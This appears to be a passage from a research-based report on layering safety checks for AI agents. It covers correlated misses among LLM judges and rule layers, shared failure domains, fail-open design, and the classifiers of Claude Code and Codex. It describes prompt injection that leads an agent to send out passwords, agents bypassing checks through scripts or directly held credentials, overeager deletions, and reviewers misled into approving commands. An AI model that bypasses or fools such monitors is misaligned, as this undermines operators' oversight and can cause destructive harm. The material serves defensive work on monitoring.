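| GPT-5.5 and one Anthropic judge | 27–32 | 1.34–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
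| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The median correlation between misses, φ, is 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rule layer paired with a judge. By the strict count, the rule layer with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. But if a review counts as a catch, the four judges together let through five harmful actions, and only the rule layer with GPT-5.5 let through fewer, with two.

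Judges miss some of the same actions partly because those actions are harder to catch. Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other checks missed it, and attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which checks supply the rating and how reviews count. The rest could come from difficulty that the rating didn't capture or from a weakness that the judges share. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, don't seem to explain it. Among actions of similar difficulty, they got past two judges at once no more often than plain ones, and perhaps less often.

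### What one more check catches

An operator who already runs several judges needs to know how many of their joint misses another check would catch. By the strict count, the three Anthropic judges all missed 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 catches 13 of these, while adding the rule layer instead catches 28. Yang repeated the comparison for all four possible sets of three judges. In total, the rule layer caught 86 joint misses and the fourth judge caught 22, with some actions counted more than once.

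Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught none of the actions that any of the four sets of three judges had missed. Nearly all its new catches were in the collection of cloud-related actions, where all four judges had already caught every one of them. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, still caught nine joint misses across the four sets. Someone writing new rules for a stack like this would do better to start from the actions that every existing check missed than from the rule layer's own misses.

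The pack also lowered the rule layer's readings on Yang's measure. On the cloud collection, the reading for the rule layer and Opus fell from 2.05 equivalent layers to 1.88, although the number of actions both missed did not change. The rule layer now missed fewer actions overall, so the misses it shared with Opus made up a larger proportion of its total. A lower n therefore doesn't always mean weaker protection, and an operator should also look at the joint miss rate.

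### When a check refers an action to a person

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while each of the other checks did so on 17 or fewer. If those reviews count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions and was by far the best check. Under the strict count, which treats reviews as misses, it missed 9.8%, much like the others.

Yang found that five conclusions depended on this choice, and each looked better for GPT-5.5 when reviews counted as catches. GPT-5.5 then appeared more accurate and less correlated with the other judges, and using a second vendor appeared to help more. As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 added 21 catches, compared with 13 under the strict count. In one of the collections, stacks with a rule layer had a statistically significant advantage over pairs of judges in six of 12 comparisons when reviews counted as catches, and in all 12 under the strict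 count. Yang calls all five reversals, though the last two are changes of degree.

The right count depends on how many of the referred actions the human reviewer would stop. If the reviewer did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would stop about six of the 47. GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would then miss 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure. A referral might work better than an ordinary permission prompt if it warns the reviewer that a check was inconclusive, but Yang had no human reviewers to test this with.

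### Where the result may not hold

The rule layer's 13.4% miss rate depends on the mix of actions. Yang's project tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after failures on another, and the rule layer missed only about 6% of the harmful actions in those two collections. On the cloud collection, which the default rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if its errors there were fully independent of a judge's, adding the rule layer would only cut the judge's misses roughly in half.

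Pooling the three collections also makes the rule layer look more independent than it is within some of them. With reviews counted as catches, its median correlation with the judges was about −0.08 on the tuning collection and +0.09 and +0.10 on the other two, which average nearly zero. Within collections, the odds that a judge missed an action were between 1.7 and 4 times as high if the rule layer had also missed it, although each of these results could be due to chance. The pooled ratios were only 0.7 to 2.2, probably because most of the rule layer's misses were on the cloud collection, where most of the judges did fairly well.

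Many operators run agents in a single domain, so the correlation within a collection is more relevant to them than the pooled correlation. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would both miss 1.9% of them at φ = 0.1, compared with 4.6% at φ = 0.4, which is close to the correlation Yang measured between judges.

Yang stresses that failing to detect a correlation doesn't establish independence. Yang tested whether the odds ratio between the rule layer's misses and each judge's misses reliably lay between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence. No pair passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.3 to 10 because they had only two misses in common. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required the correlation coefficient φ to be below 0.30. Yang discarded that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though their misses clearly coincide.

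The rule layer did worse on RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky shell commands. It missed 431 of 558 (77%), and the three Anthropic judges each missed between 336 and 407. These counts are high partly because Yang scored a warning as a miss. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main data. They were still more independent than pairs of judges, which scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Most of the extra joint misses by the rule layer and a judge occurred because some commands were hard for both, but an operator suffers the same damage whatever the cause.

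Nobody tried to evade the checks. An attacker who can read the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them, and then only has to get past the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of chatbot safeguards against adaptive attackers and found that the safeguards didn't fail independently, but their study design couldn't show how much of the overlap in failures came from the safeguards themselves.

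All three main collections also come from Yang's own project. A language model wrote the actions in the cloud collection, and Yang dropped 31 of the original 224 because a human reviewer disagreed with the label. The remaining cases are the clearer ones, and a rule layer and a judge may both be more likely to fail on ambiguous actions, so the data may understate how often both miss the same action.

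### False positives on the harmless actions

Yang's preprint does not report how many of the 379 harmless actions a stack would flag, but its figures for each model give a range. Haiku wrongly flagged 18, Opus 16 and Sonnet 4. Under the veto rule, Haiku and Opus together would flag between 18 and 34, or 4.7% to 9.0%.

The overlap is known for one pair, the rule layer and a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Yang added later. Of the 246 harmless actions in two of the collections, each check wrongly flagged 17, including six that both flagged. A veto stack of the two would therefore flag 28, or 11.4%, compared with about 33 if their false positives were independent. The correlation is 0.31 for false positives but only about 0.06 for misses, which suits an operator because overlapping false positives block fewer harmless actions and nearly independent misses let fewer harmful ones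 through.

The six shared false positives were commands from network, monitoring and software-deployment work that look like data theft or probing. Yang warns against relying on so few cases. The other four judges each shared at most one false positive with the rule layer, so almost all their wrong blocks would add to its 6.9% false-positive rate. Stacking two checks can therefore give nearly all the protection expected from independent checks and still block far more harmless work than either check alone.

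These counts also vary a lot with how a judge is run. A judge recorded as the same version of Sonnet flagged six harmless actions in Yang's earlier panel and 76 in a later run with different batches and instructions. An operator therefore can't assume that a published false positive rate will hold in its own system.

Adding checks can increase false positives without catching anything new. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses several classifiers to detect changes in a safety system's input, and any one of them can raise the alarm. The best classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier detected no more.

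### Judges from different companies

Taking the second judge from another company added little independence in Yang's data. The DeepSeek judge gives the cleanest test, because there is no record of exactly how verdicts were collected from GPT-5.5, the other judge from outside Anthropic. By the strict count, pairing the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with the rule layer gave 1.83.

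Researchers had already found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company on that leaderboard, and about seven points higher on a larger one with 349 models. On both leaderboards, pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

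Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and takes into account the probabilities each model gives to its answers. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The data show a correlation but can't identify its cause, so a future model might break the pattern.

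Work on panels of LLM judges gives similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. Kohli summarizes a panel of k judges by its effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With an average correlation φ̄ of 0.39, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced that number to 1.9. Judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than judges from different companies. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

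This formula measures how much information an average of votes contains, which matters for a majority rule. The veto rule depends instead on how often every judge is wrong on the same item. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, while we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent. Yang's formula converts this result into about 2.6 equivalent layers for the nine judges, which is a generous figure because judges could be wrong in different ways.

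The strongest recent models are even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses is better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In a wider group of six frontier judges, including three Google Gemini models, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

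Much weaker models did err on different cases. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge, one whose parameters anyone can download, was 0.07. If a frontier judge is wrong 8% of the time on harmful and harmless actions alike, and is paired with another frontier judge of the same accuracy at φ = 0.56, both would miss about 4.8% of harmful actions. Pairing it with a small judge that is wrong 34% of the time lowers that to about 3.6%, because the small judge catches more of the first one's misses. But because the small judge is wrong so often, that pair would also block about 38% of harmless actions under the veto rule, compared with 11% for the two frontier judges.

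Early evidence suggests that replacing a chat model judge with another kind of trained model may not be enough to get different errors. Yang lists judges that aren't chat models as an untested case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two such judges, called "decision models", on rating texts against written criteria. Their errors were correlated with those of LLM judges, and LLM judges repeated nearly all the errors that one of the decision models made confidently. The study covered only these two models and didn't test them on agent actions.

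### From answering questions to judging actions

The correlations in these text tasks are similar to Yang's for agent actions. Kohli found an average of 0.39, and Hossain and colleagues found 0.60 for their three frontier judges when the task was to choose the safer of two responses. Yang's median for pairs of judges is 0.43. It would be surprising if so many judges shared errors on text but failed independently on shell commands. Without any data, an operator would be safer assuming a φ of about 0.4 between two LLM judges than assuming zero.

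The exact figures transfer less well to checks on actions. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two checks that both miss a harmful action always give the same wrong answer, "allow", so the 60% has no direct counterpart for a stack of checks. In preference tests the only possible error is picking the worse response, so these tests don't separate misses from false positives. For checks on actions, the correlation between two checks' misses can be very different from the correlation between their false positives, as the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge show.

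A model's accuracy on texts can also be a poor guide to its accuracy on actions. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the text-safety model Llama Guard missed 15% of a curated set of violations. It missed 46% in a test where an attacker had planted instructions for an agent, while blocking about as many harmless cases as in the first test. Since the joint miss rate depends on each check's miss rate as well as on φ, a pair chosen on text benchmarks could do much worse than expected even if φ were the same for actions as for texts.

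Evidence from judges of whole agent conversations is more encouraging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four LLM judges decide whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, and combining them partly cancelled out their biases. But judges that often disagree because some are stricter than others can still miss the same hard cases. Deciding whether a task succeeded also differs from deciding whether a single command is dangerous.

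Studies of language models also suggest that an LLM judge may share errors with the agent it checks. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. Yang's test could not detect shared errors, because its harmful actions didn't come from an agent at work.

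In Claude Code, the agent and its classifier are both Claude models, so when the classifier wrongly treats an action as approved by the user, the agent may have made the same mistake in proposing it. A rule that requires recorded consent for a deletion wouldn't depend on either model's interpretation of the conversation.

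## What puts two checks in the same failure domain?

Two checks are in the same failure domain if a single fault can disable both. A rule layer and an LLM judge can err on entirely different actions and still share a failure domain, because one crashed server can stop both. The agent may also find a route around both checks while they are running, or somebody with the right password may switch them off. Yang's tests can't detect any of this, because they compare the verdicts of checks that are all running.

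### What two checks can share

| Resource | A single fault that disables both checks | What separation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Process and host | The program crashes, or its machine runs out of memory | The checks run on different machines |
| Network and identity service | Neither check can reach or log in to the systems it needs | Each check has its own network route, and at least one can verify logins locally |
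| Credentials | The agent finds the key that both checks guard and uses it directly | The agent never holds the key |
| Configuration store | Somebody empties the record from which both checks read their rules | Separate stores, with different people allowed to edit them |
| Model provider | An outage or a suspended account stops both LLM judges | Judges from two providers, or one check with no model in it |
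| Cloud region | The region goes down | A second region for the other check and for everything it calls |
| Operating team | The team makes the same mistake in maintaining both | Different teams under different managers |
| Administrator | A thief steals the one account that can turn off both | Nobody has the right to change both |

Running two checks as separate programs may not be enough to put them in separate failure domains. Preckshot argues in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994, NUREG/CR-6303), a guide for nuclear regulators, that independence is difficult to defend when only the operating system separates two programs on one computer. Separate computers can also disrupt each other over a network. To contain such faults, Preckshot asks for no shared memory, one-way communication, and programs that keep working whatever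 the network does.

Two suppliers may also share a dependency. Preckshot notes that two companies may relabel and sell identical circuit boards from one manufacturer. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, that telecommunications providers may share physical lines. An operator with judges from two model providers should ask whether both run in the same cloud region, and whether its own software reaches both through one gateway.

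A shared credential can let an agent bypass checks that are working correctly. For example, a check on the PocketOS agent's database tool would not have intercepted the deletion, because the agent called the hosting company directly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe systems that keep credentials away from the agent. In one of them, a separate custodian program holds the credential, verifies that the user approved the exact operation, and carries it out. The agent then has no credential it could use to bypass the checks, but every protected action depends on the custodian.

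### Checks inside and outside the agent's software

Suppose an operator builds a rule layer and an LLM judge into the agent's framework, the software that turns the model's output into tool calls, and the framework consults both before each call. If the agent runs a script it wrote, both checks receive the command that starts the script, but not the requests the script then sends to the database. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor at this point receives only the actions an agent declares, and instead places its own monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated environment, where all traffic in and out has to pass.

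Two checks can also fail together if both rely on the framework's pause to hold back other actions in the same step. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause.

In Khan's tests with live models, an action escaped this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made one change at a time, so the flaw had no effect. Khan's remedy, a gate outside the framework, stopped every violation in the tests and took about 1 ms per change. The gate works only if every action with an outside effect has to go through it.

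Now suppose the operator keeps the rule layer in the framework but has the payment service enforce the second check, a daily limit on payouts from the agent's account. If a bug or a script skips the rule layer, the limit still applies because the service enforces it on every request. A database can provide the same protection by denying the agent's account permission to delete tables.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) cites computer scientist James Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor, the component that enforces access rules. The monitor must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A payout limit can meet all three for payments, as long as the agent's credential can't raise it. A check in the framework fails the first criterion if scripts can bypass it, and the second if the agent can edit the framework's files.

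The payment service receives the amount and the recipient but usually not what the user asked for. Zhou and Zhang point out that controls at outer boundaries like this one are only as precise as the match between the policy and the information available there. A payment of $150 to the wrong supplier stays under the limit, while a judge given the conversation might catch the mistake. The limit also doesn't cover emails or deletions. An operator who can place only one check outside the framework should put it at the service where a skipped check would do the most damage.

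### Two outages

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers lost access to DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to an empty record in DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for these records, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry them out. The copies run in separate groups of data centers and, according to AWS, operate "fully independently".

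That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had confirmed at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it reached DynamoDB's record, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Meanwhile, the second Enactor had started its clean-up of plans that were many generations old, and it deleted the one that was now in force. This removed every address from the record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had to intervene by hand and took more than two and a half hours to restore the DNS information.

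The three Enactors worked from the same series of plans, and each could overwrite the same DNS record. They were copies of one program, so they presumably also shared the flaw in its code. Running copies in separate locations protects against a power cut at one location, but not against one copy undoing another's work. Similarly, if two copies of a rule layer read the same rule file and somebody empties it, both copies lose their rules, wherever they run.

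The outage also stopped customers worldwide from running queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half if they logged in through AWS's identity service. Redshift was looking up their user groups through an interface in Northern Virginia. Customers with logins local to Redshift did not have this problem. A check in Frankfurt therefore shares a failure domain with one in Virginia if it has to log in through Virginia.

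Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that connects its data centers. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess capacity disconnected the entire backbone. The company had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their own addresses from the internet if they can't reach the data centers, because losing contact usually means the connection is unhealthy. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their addresses. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them. Engineers also lost their normal remote access and their backup access, and many of their repair tools didn't work without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security delayed them further.

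The health test at every Facebook DNS site depended on the backbone, and both the public service and many of the repair tools depended on DNS. It is unknown whether the audit tool shared anything with the system that ran the command. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the exact command, tool and bug are uncertain and that Facebook declined to tell it more. The incident is good evidence that a single check can miss a disastrous command and that the same fault can disable the tools for repairing the damage, but it is not a documented case of two checks missing the same command. If an agent's off switch uses the same login service as the checks, the operator could lose both at once.

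### Failing closed and failing open

A check that fails open lets every action through while it is down, and one that fails closed blocks them all.

Suppose two fail-closed checks are each available 99.9% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are available 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time. Each check is down for about 8.8 hours a year, so the agent can't take checked actions for about 17.5 hours. If the checks always go down together, the agent is blocked for only about 8.8 hours. An operator who looks only at uptime may therefore want to put both checks on the same server.

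Failing open avoids these stoppages, but an outage can then cause unnoticed misses, because a check that isn't running doesn't report anything. Suppose that each check misses 10% of harmful actions while running and that the checks' errors are independent. While one check is down, the stack misses 10% of harmful actions instead of 1%, and while both are down, it misses all of them. Averaged over a year, the miss rate rises only to 1.02% if the outages are independent, or to 1.10% if they always coincide.

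These averages assume that harmful actions are no more common during outages than at other times. An attacker who can overload a judge with requests can choose when it fails, and an agent may make more mistakes when other services are failing. A check that fails open should at least raise an alarm, and the operator should review the actions that ran without it.

A check can also be running but return invalid answers. AWS designed its Support Center to fail open, bypassing a subsystem for account data if that subsystem failed to answer properly. During the October outage, the subsystem returned invalid responses that did not trigger the bypass, and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers. For an agent, wrongly allowing an action is more dangerous than wrongly blocking one. If the software runs every action unless the judge's reply contains the word "block", an empty reply counts as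 permission. Running an action only after an explicit "allow" is safer.

A NIST control for filters that inspect data moving between systems requires an organization to choose what happens when a filter fails to process something. The organization can choose to block, strip, modify or quarantine the data, but not to let it through unchanged. For an agent, quarantine would mean holding the action until the check recovers or a person reviews it.

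Failing closed is usually better for irreversible actions, because most deletions can wait an hour. For urgent actions, NIST's catalogue includes an audited override that lets people in named roles bypass an access control under specified conditions. But anyone who can override both checks puts them in the same failure domain, so that power belongs on the operator's list of shared resources.

### What nuclear and security guidance asks for

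Preckshot's guide covers common-cause failures, which it calls common-mode failures. Spare copies of a device protect against random breakdowns, but all the copies may contain the same design error. The guide therefore distinguishes six kinds of diversity and, for each, ranks the differences that help most. It predates AI agents, so this table's last column is only an analogy.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference, according to Preckshot | Possible counterpart in checks on agents |
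|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | A fixed rule and an LLM judge |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Servers with different kinds of processor from different makers |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Blocking a deletion, and delaying it so that somebody can undo it |
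| Human | Different companies | A check built by the operator and one built by the payment service |
| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | The user's request and the contents of the storage volume |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | A list of forbidden actions and a list of permitted ones |

Preckshot ranks a different programming language last among the software differences, so translating a rule layer into another language would add little diversity. Among human differences, having different managers matters more than having different programmers, because managers control resources and set the working culture. Two checks written by different people on the same team may therefore be less diverse than they appear.

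Diverse checks also need to be independent. Preckshot assumes that diverse parts that are not independent will fail together. By that standard, a rule layer and a judge in the same process count as one check when the process crashes, even though their designs are very different.

The nuclear rules that the guide supports require a plant's designers to assume each common-mode failure in turn. If a failure could disable a safety function, the designers must provide a different means of protection and document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it. The control room also needs manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. The regulator still updates its guidance on common-cause failures from hidden design defects, and in May 2024 it issued the ninth revision of NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

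NIST's dual authorization control is much narrower. It requires two authorized people to approve a command before it runs, and each organization decides which commands this covers. The control is meant to reduce insider risk, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST also tells organizations to consider the danger of delay where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. A related control requires two qualified people to delete backups. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its data, so such a rule would have had to cover deleting the volume itself.

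A rule layer and an LLM judge don't satisfy dual authorization, because neither is a person. Two people can satisfy its wording even if both approve through an app whose administrator can reset their passwords. Other controls in the catalogue restrict what administrators can do, so adopting only dual authorization protects an operator against one dishonest approver but not against a fault in the approval system.

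### A refund agent, resource by resource

For example, an online shop might have an agent that issues refunds through a payment service. The shop believes it has two checks: a rule layer that refuses refunds above $200 and an LLM judge that reads the conversation with the customer. The payment service also has a matching rule, which refuses a refund unless it matches an earlier payment and goes back to the same card. The shop switched this rule on years ago and doesn't think of it as a check on the agent.

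| Resource | Rule layer | LLM judge | Matching rule | Shared between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process and host | Agent's server | Agent's server, which calls the judge and acts on its answer | Payment company's servers | Rule layer and judge |
| Network and identity service | Shop's | Shop's | Payment company's | Rule layer and judge |
| Credentials | Guards a refund key on the agent's server | Guards the same key | Applies to every use of the key | Rule layer and judge |
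| Configuration store | Shop's settings database | Shop's settings database | Payment company's dashboard | Rule layer and judge |
| Model provider | None | One outside company | None | None |
| Cloud region | Northern Virginia | Northern Virginia | Unknown | Rule layer and judge, possibly all three |
| Operating team | Software team | Software team | Finance team | Rule layer and judge |
| Administrator | Head of software | Head of software | Head of software | All three |

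Preckshot's method divides a system into blocks to find its weak points. A block is the smallest part whose internal faults can credibly be expected not to spread. The analyst assumes each block in turn fails in the worst credible way and looks at what protection remains.

If the agent's server fails in the worst way, the agent can use the refund key without passing either of the shop's checks, but the payment service still refuses to send money to a card that never paid. If the model provider goes down, only the judge stops working. If a thief takes over the head of software's account, the thief can switch off all three checks.

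The shop's two checks therefore protect against a server fault no better than one would. When the server is working, having both still helps because they can catch different harmful refunds. For example, a customer may ask for $150 back after accepting a replacement. That refund is below $200 and matches a real payment, so only the judge could stop it.

A check's location can matter more than its miss rate. Suppose that the rule layer and the judge each miss 10% of harmful refunds, with independent errors, and that a software fault skips both on 0.5% of refunds. Without the matching rule, the shop would miss 0.5% + 99.5% × 1%, or about 1.5%, of harmful refunds. Adding a third check on the same server, also with a 10% miss rate, would lower this only to about 0.6%, because the fault would skip that check too. Adding the matching rule instead, which the fault would not skip, would lower it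 to 0.45% even if the rule missed 30% of harmful refunds. That figure assumes that the matching rule's errors are independent of the others, but it and the rule layer would both allow many small, undeserved refunds to real customers, so the actual figure would probably be higher.

The shop's easiest improvement is to transfer the payment dashboard from the head of software to the head of finance. No single account could then switch off all three checks. If the payment service allows it, the shop could also require both people to approve any change to the matching rule (dual authorization).

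## When do two checks depend on the same data?

Two checks can run on separate servers, under separate administrators, and still both fail because of one wrong fact. Suppose the refund shop's order database lists a $15 item at $150. The rule layer allows a $150 refund because it is under the $200 limit, and the judge allows it because it matches the price in the order. The payment service's matching rule refuses the refund because it uses the service's own record of what the customer paid.

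Two checks can share four kinds of data, and each needs a different remedy:

| Shared data | How one error passes through both checks | How to break the link |
|---|---|---|
| What the checks read at run time, such as the conversation | A user's vague "clean this up" looks like consent to both | Give one check a different input, such as a recorded approval of the exact action |
| The record of facts they consult, such as an inventory | The record is wrong about the thing the agent wants to delete | Have one check measure the fact at the resource itself |
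| The examples and labels behind their training or tuning | The labels call a kind of harmful action harmless, and both learn to allow it | Label the second check's examples separately, or write that check from the policy |
| The test set that both had to pass | The test leaves out a kind of harmful action, or gives away the answers | Test on cases that the builders of both checks have never seen |

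### A production volume labelled "staging"

Suppose a company keeps an inventory that labels every storage volume "production" or "staging". Somebody moved customer data onto a staging volume without changing its label, and an agent assigned to remove old staging volumes proposes deleting it. The rule layer blocks deletion only of volumes labelled "production", so it allows this one. The LLM judge compares the user's request with the label, finds that they match, and allows it too. Neither check reasoned incorrectly. A more capable judge with the same information would probably give the same answer, as would a person whose approval prompt showed only the label.

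The inventory's error rate sets a lower limit on the joint miss rate. Suppose agents propose deleting 1,000 production volumes, 20 of which carry the wrong label. The rule layer misses those 20, or 2%. The judge misses them as well, plus 10% of the 980 with correct labels, which makes 118, or 11.8%. Multiplying the two rates predicts a joint miss rate of about 0.24%, but the actual rate is 2%, because the judge misses every volume that the rule layer misses. A third check that relies on the label wouldn't lower that rate.

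A second check can avoid relying on the label by querying the storage system for when the volume last received a write, or whether live traffic is reaching it. If 90% of production volumes receive a write in any given week, a check that blocks the deletion of volumes written to in the past week would catch 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones, and the joint miss rate would fall to 0.2%. That assumes mislabelled volumes are written to as often as the others. Old, forgotten volumes are probably written to less often and mislabelled more often. If half of the 20 had no recent writes, the check would miss ten, and the joint miss rate would be 1%.

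The measurements must also be independent of the inventory. If the company's monitoring software records activity only for volumes labelled "production", it will have no data on a production volume with the wrong label. The check should then block the deletion instead of treating missing data as zero writes.

A check based on recent writes will also block some harmless deletions, such as deleting a staging volume that automated tests write to every night. The operator could reduce these false positives by counting only writes from production servers. But if the check uses the same inventory to identify production servers, it depends on the inventory again.

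Claude Code's classifier also relies on names and written records. By default, it treats any host with "prod" in its name as a sensitive target for remote access, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A production server called db-3 doesn't match that rule, so it isn't treated as sensitive until somebody lists it.

The classifier also reads the same CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, as the agent. Both therefore receive rules such as "never force push", but both would also receive a false statement that db-3 is a test server. A setup command can draft the classifier's description of the company's infrastructure partly from this file. If the user accepts a draft containing the mistake, the mistake may stay in the user's settings even after somebody corrects the file. Anthropic has removed one such dependency by making the classifier ignore auto-mode rules in a project's own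 settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code's safeguards read different data at run time. A probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results, such as files and web pages, for text meant to take control of the agent. If it finds any, it warns the agent but doesn't block anything. A classifier, which can block actions, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own messages and reasoning.

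The main benefit of keeping what the agent reads from the classifier is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier judges the upload without having read the file's reason for it. The attacker has to get the text past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that looks legitimate to the classifier, which hasn't seen the text.

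It is hard to tell how much this division adds. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the same models with no additional safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a parameter came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to act on "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found the job in a query or made up the name, and the classifier receives the same call either way. Allowing such calls will sometimes let an agent cancel someone else's job, while blocking them will stop agents that looked up the right one.

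Giving a check less context can increase its false positives. A version of Anthropic's classifier that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic's documentation also says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. But adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the standard input made the classifier do worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects this is because a longer transcript is harder to read and can include more of the agent's own view of events. It published no error rates for these variants, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

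OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate reviewer agent judges actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted environment. The reviewer reads tool outputs and Codex's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can trace a job name back to a query, but it also reads whatever an attacker has planted in the results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in three categories of attack. In testing, they also found cases where somebody could mislead it into approving commands.

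In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with this reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. The two companies' agents differed in too many ways to attribute the gap between their results to what the reviewers read. The two designs could complement each other under a veto rule, because an injection that gets past a check that reads tool results would still have to get past one that doesn't, and the check that reads them could catch invented names that the other can't recognize.

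### Consent that two checks misread

A second check that reads the same conversation could easily repeat the classifier's most common mistake, which is misreading the user's earlier consent. Suppose a user approved deleting one old branch this morning, and the agent now wants to delete ten. Both checks have to decide from the same words whether that approval covers the other nine. Running the second check on another company's model may not help much, since models from different companies often misjudge the same cases.

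Anthropic's classifier missed nine of 52 overeager actions. If five of those misses involved misread consent, and a second judge repeated those five but caught the other four, the two checks together would miss five of the 52 actions, or about 10%. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's prompt, but each change's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. An approval normally covers one action. These rules reduce the room for interpretation, but the classifier still has to interpret the conversation. A second check that requires a recorded approval of the exact action avoids that interpretation, but it would block a deletion the user had clearly requested in the chat until the user confirmed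 it again.

A shared conversation can also lose information. When it gets long, Claude Code may compress it and drop a user's instruction such as "don't push". The classifier looks for such limits in the conversation each time, so it will miss the dropped instruction, as will any other check that reads the same text. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, because it is stored in the settings rather than in the conversation.

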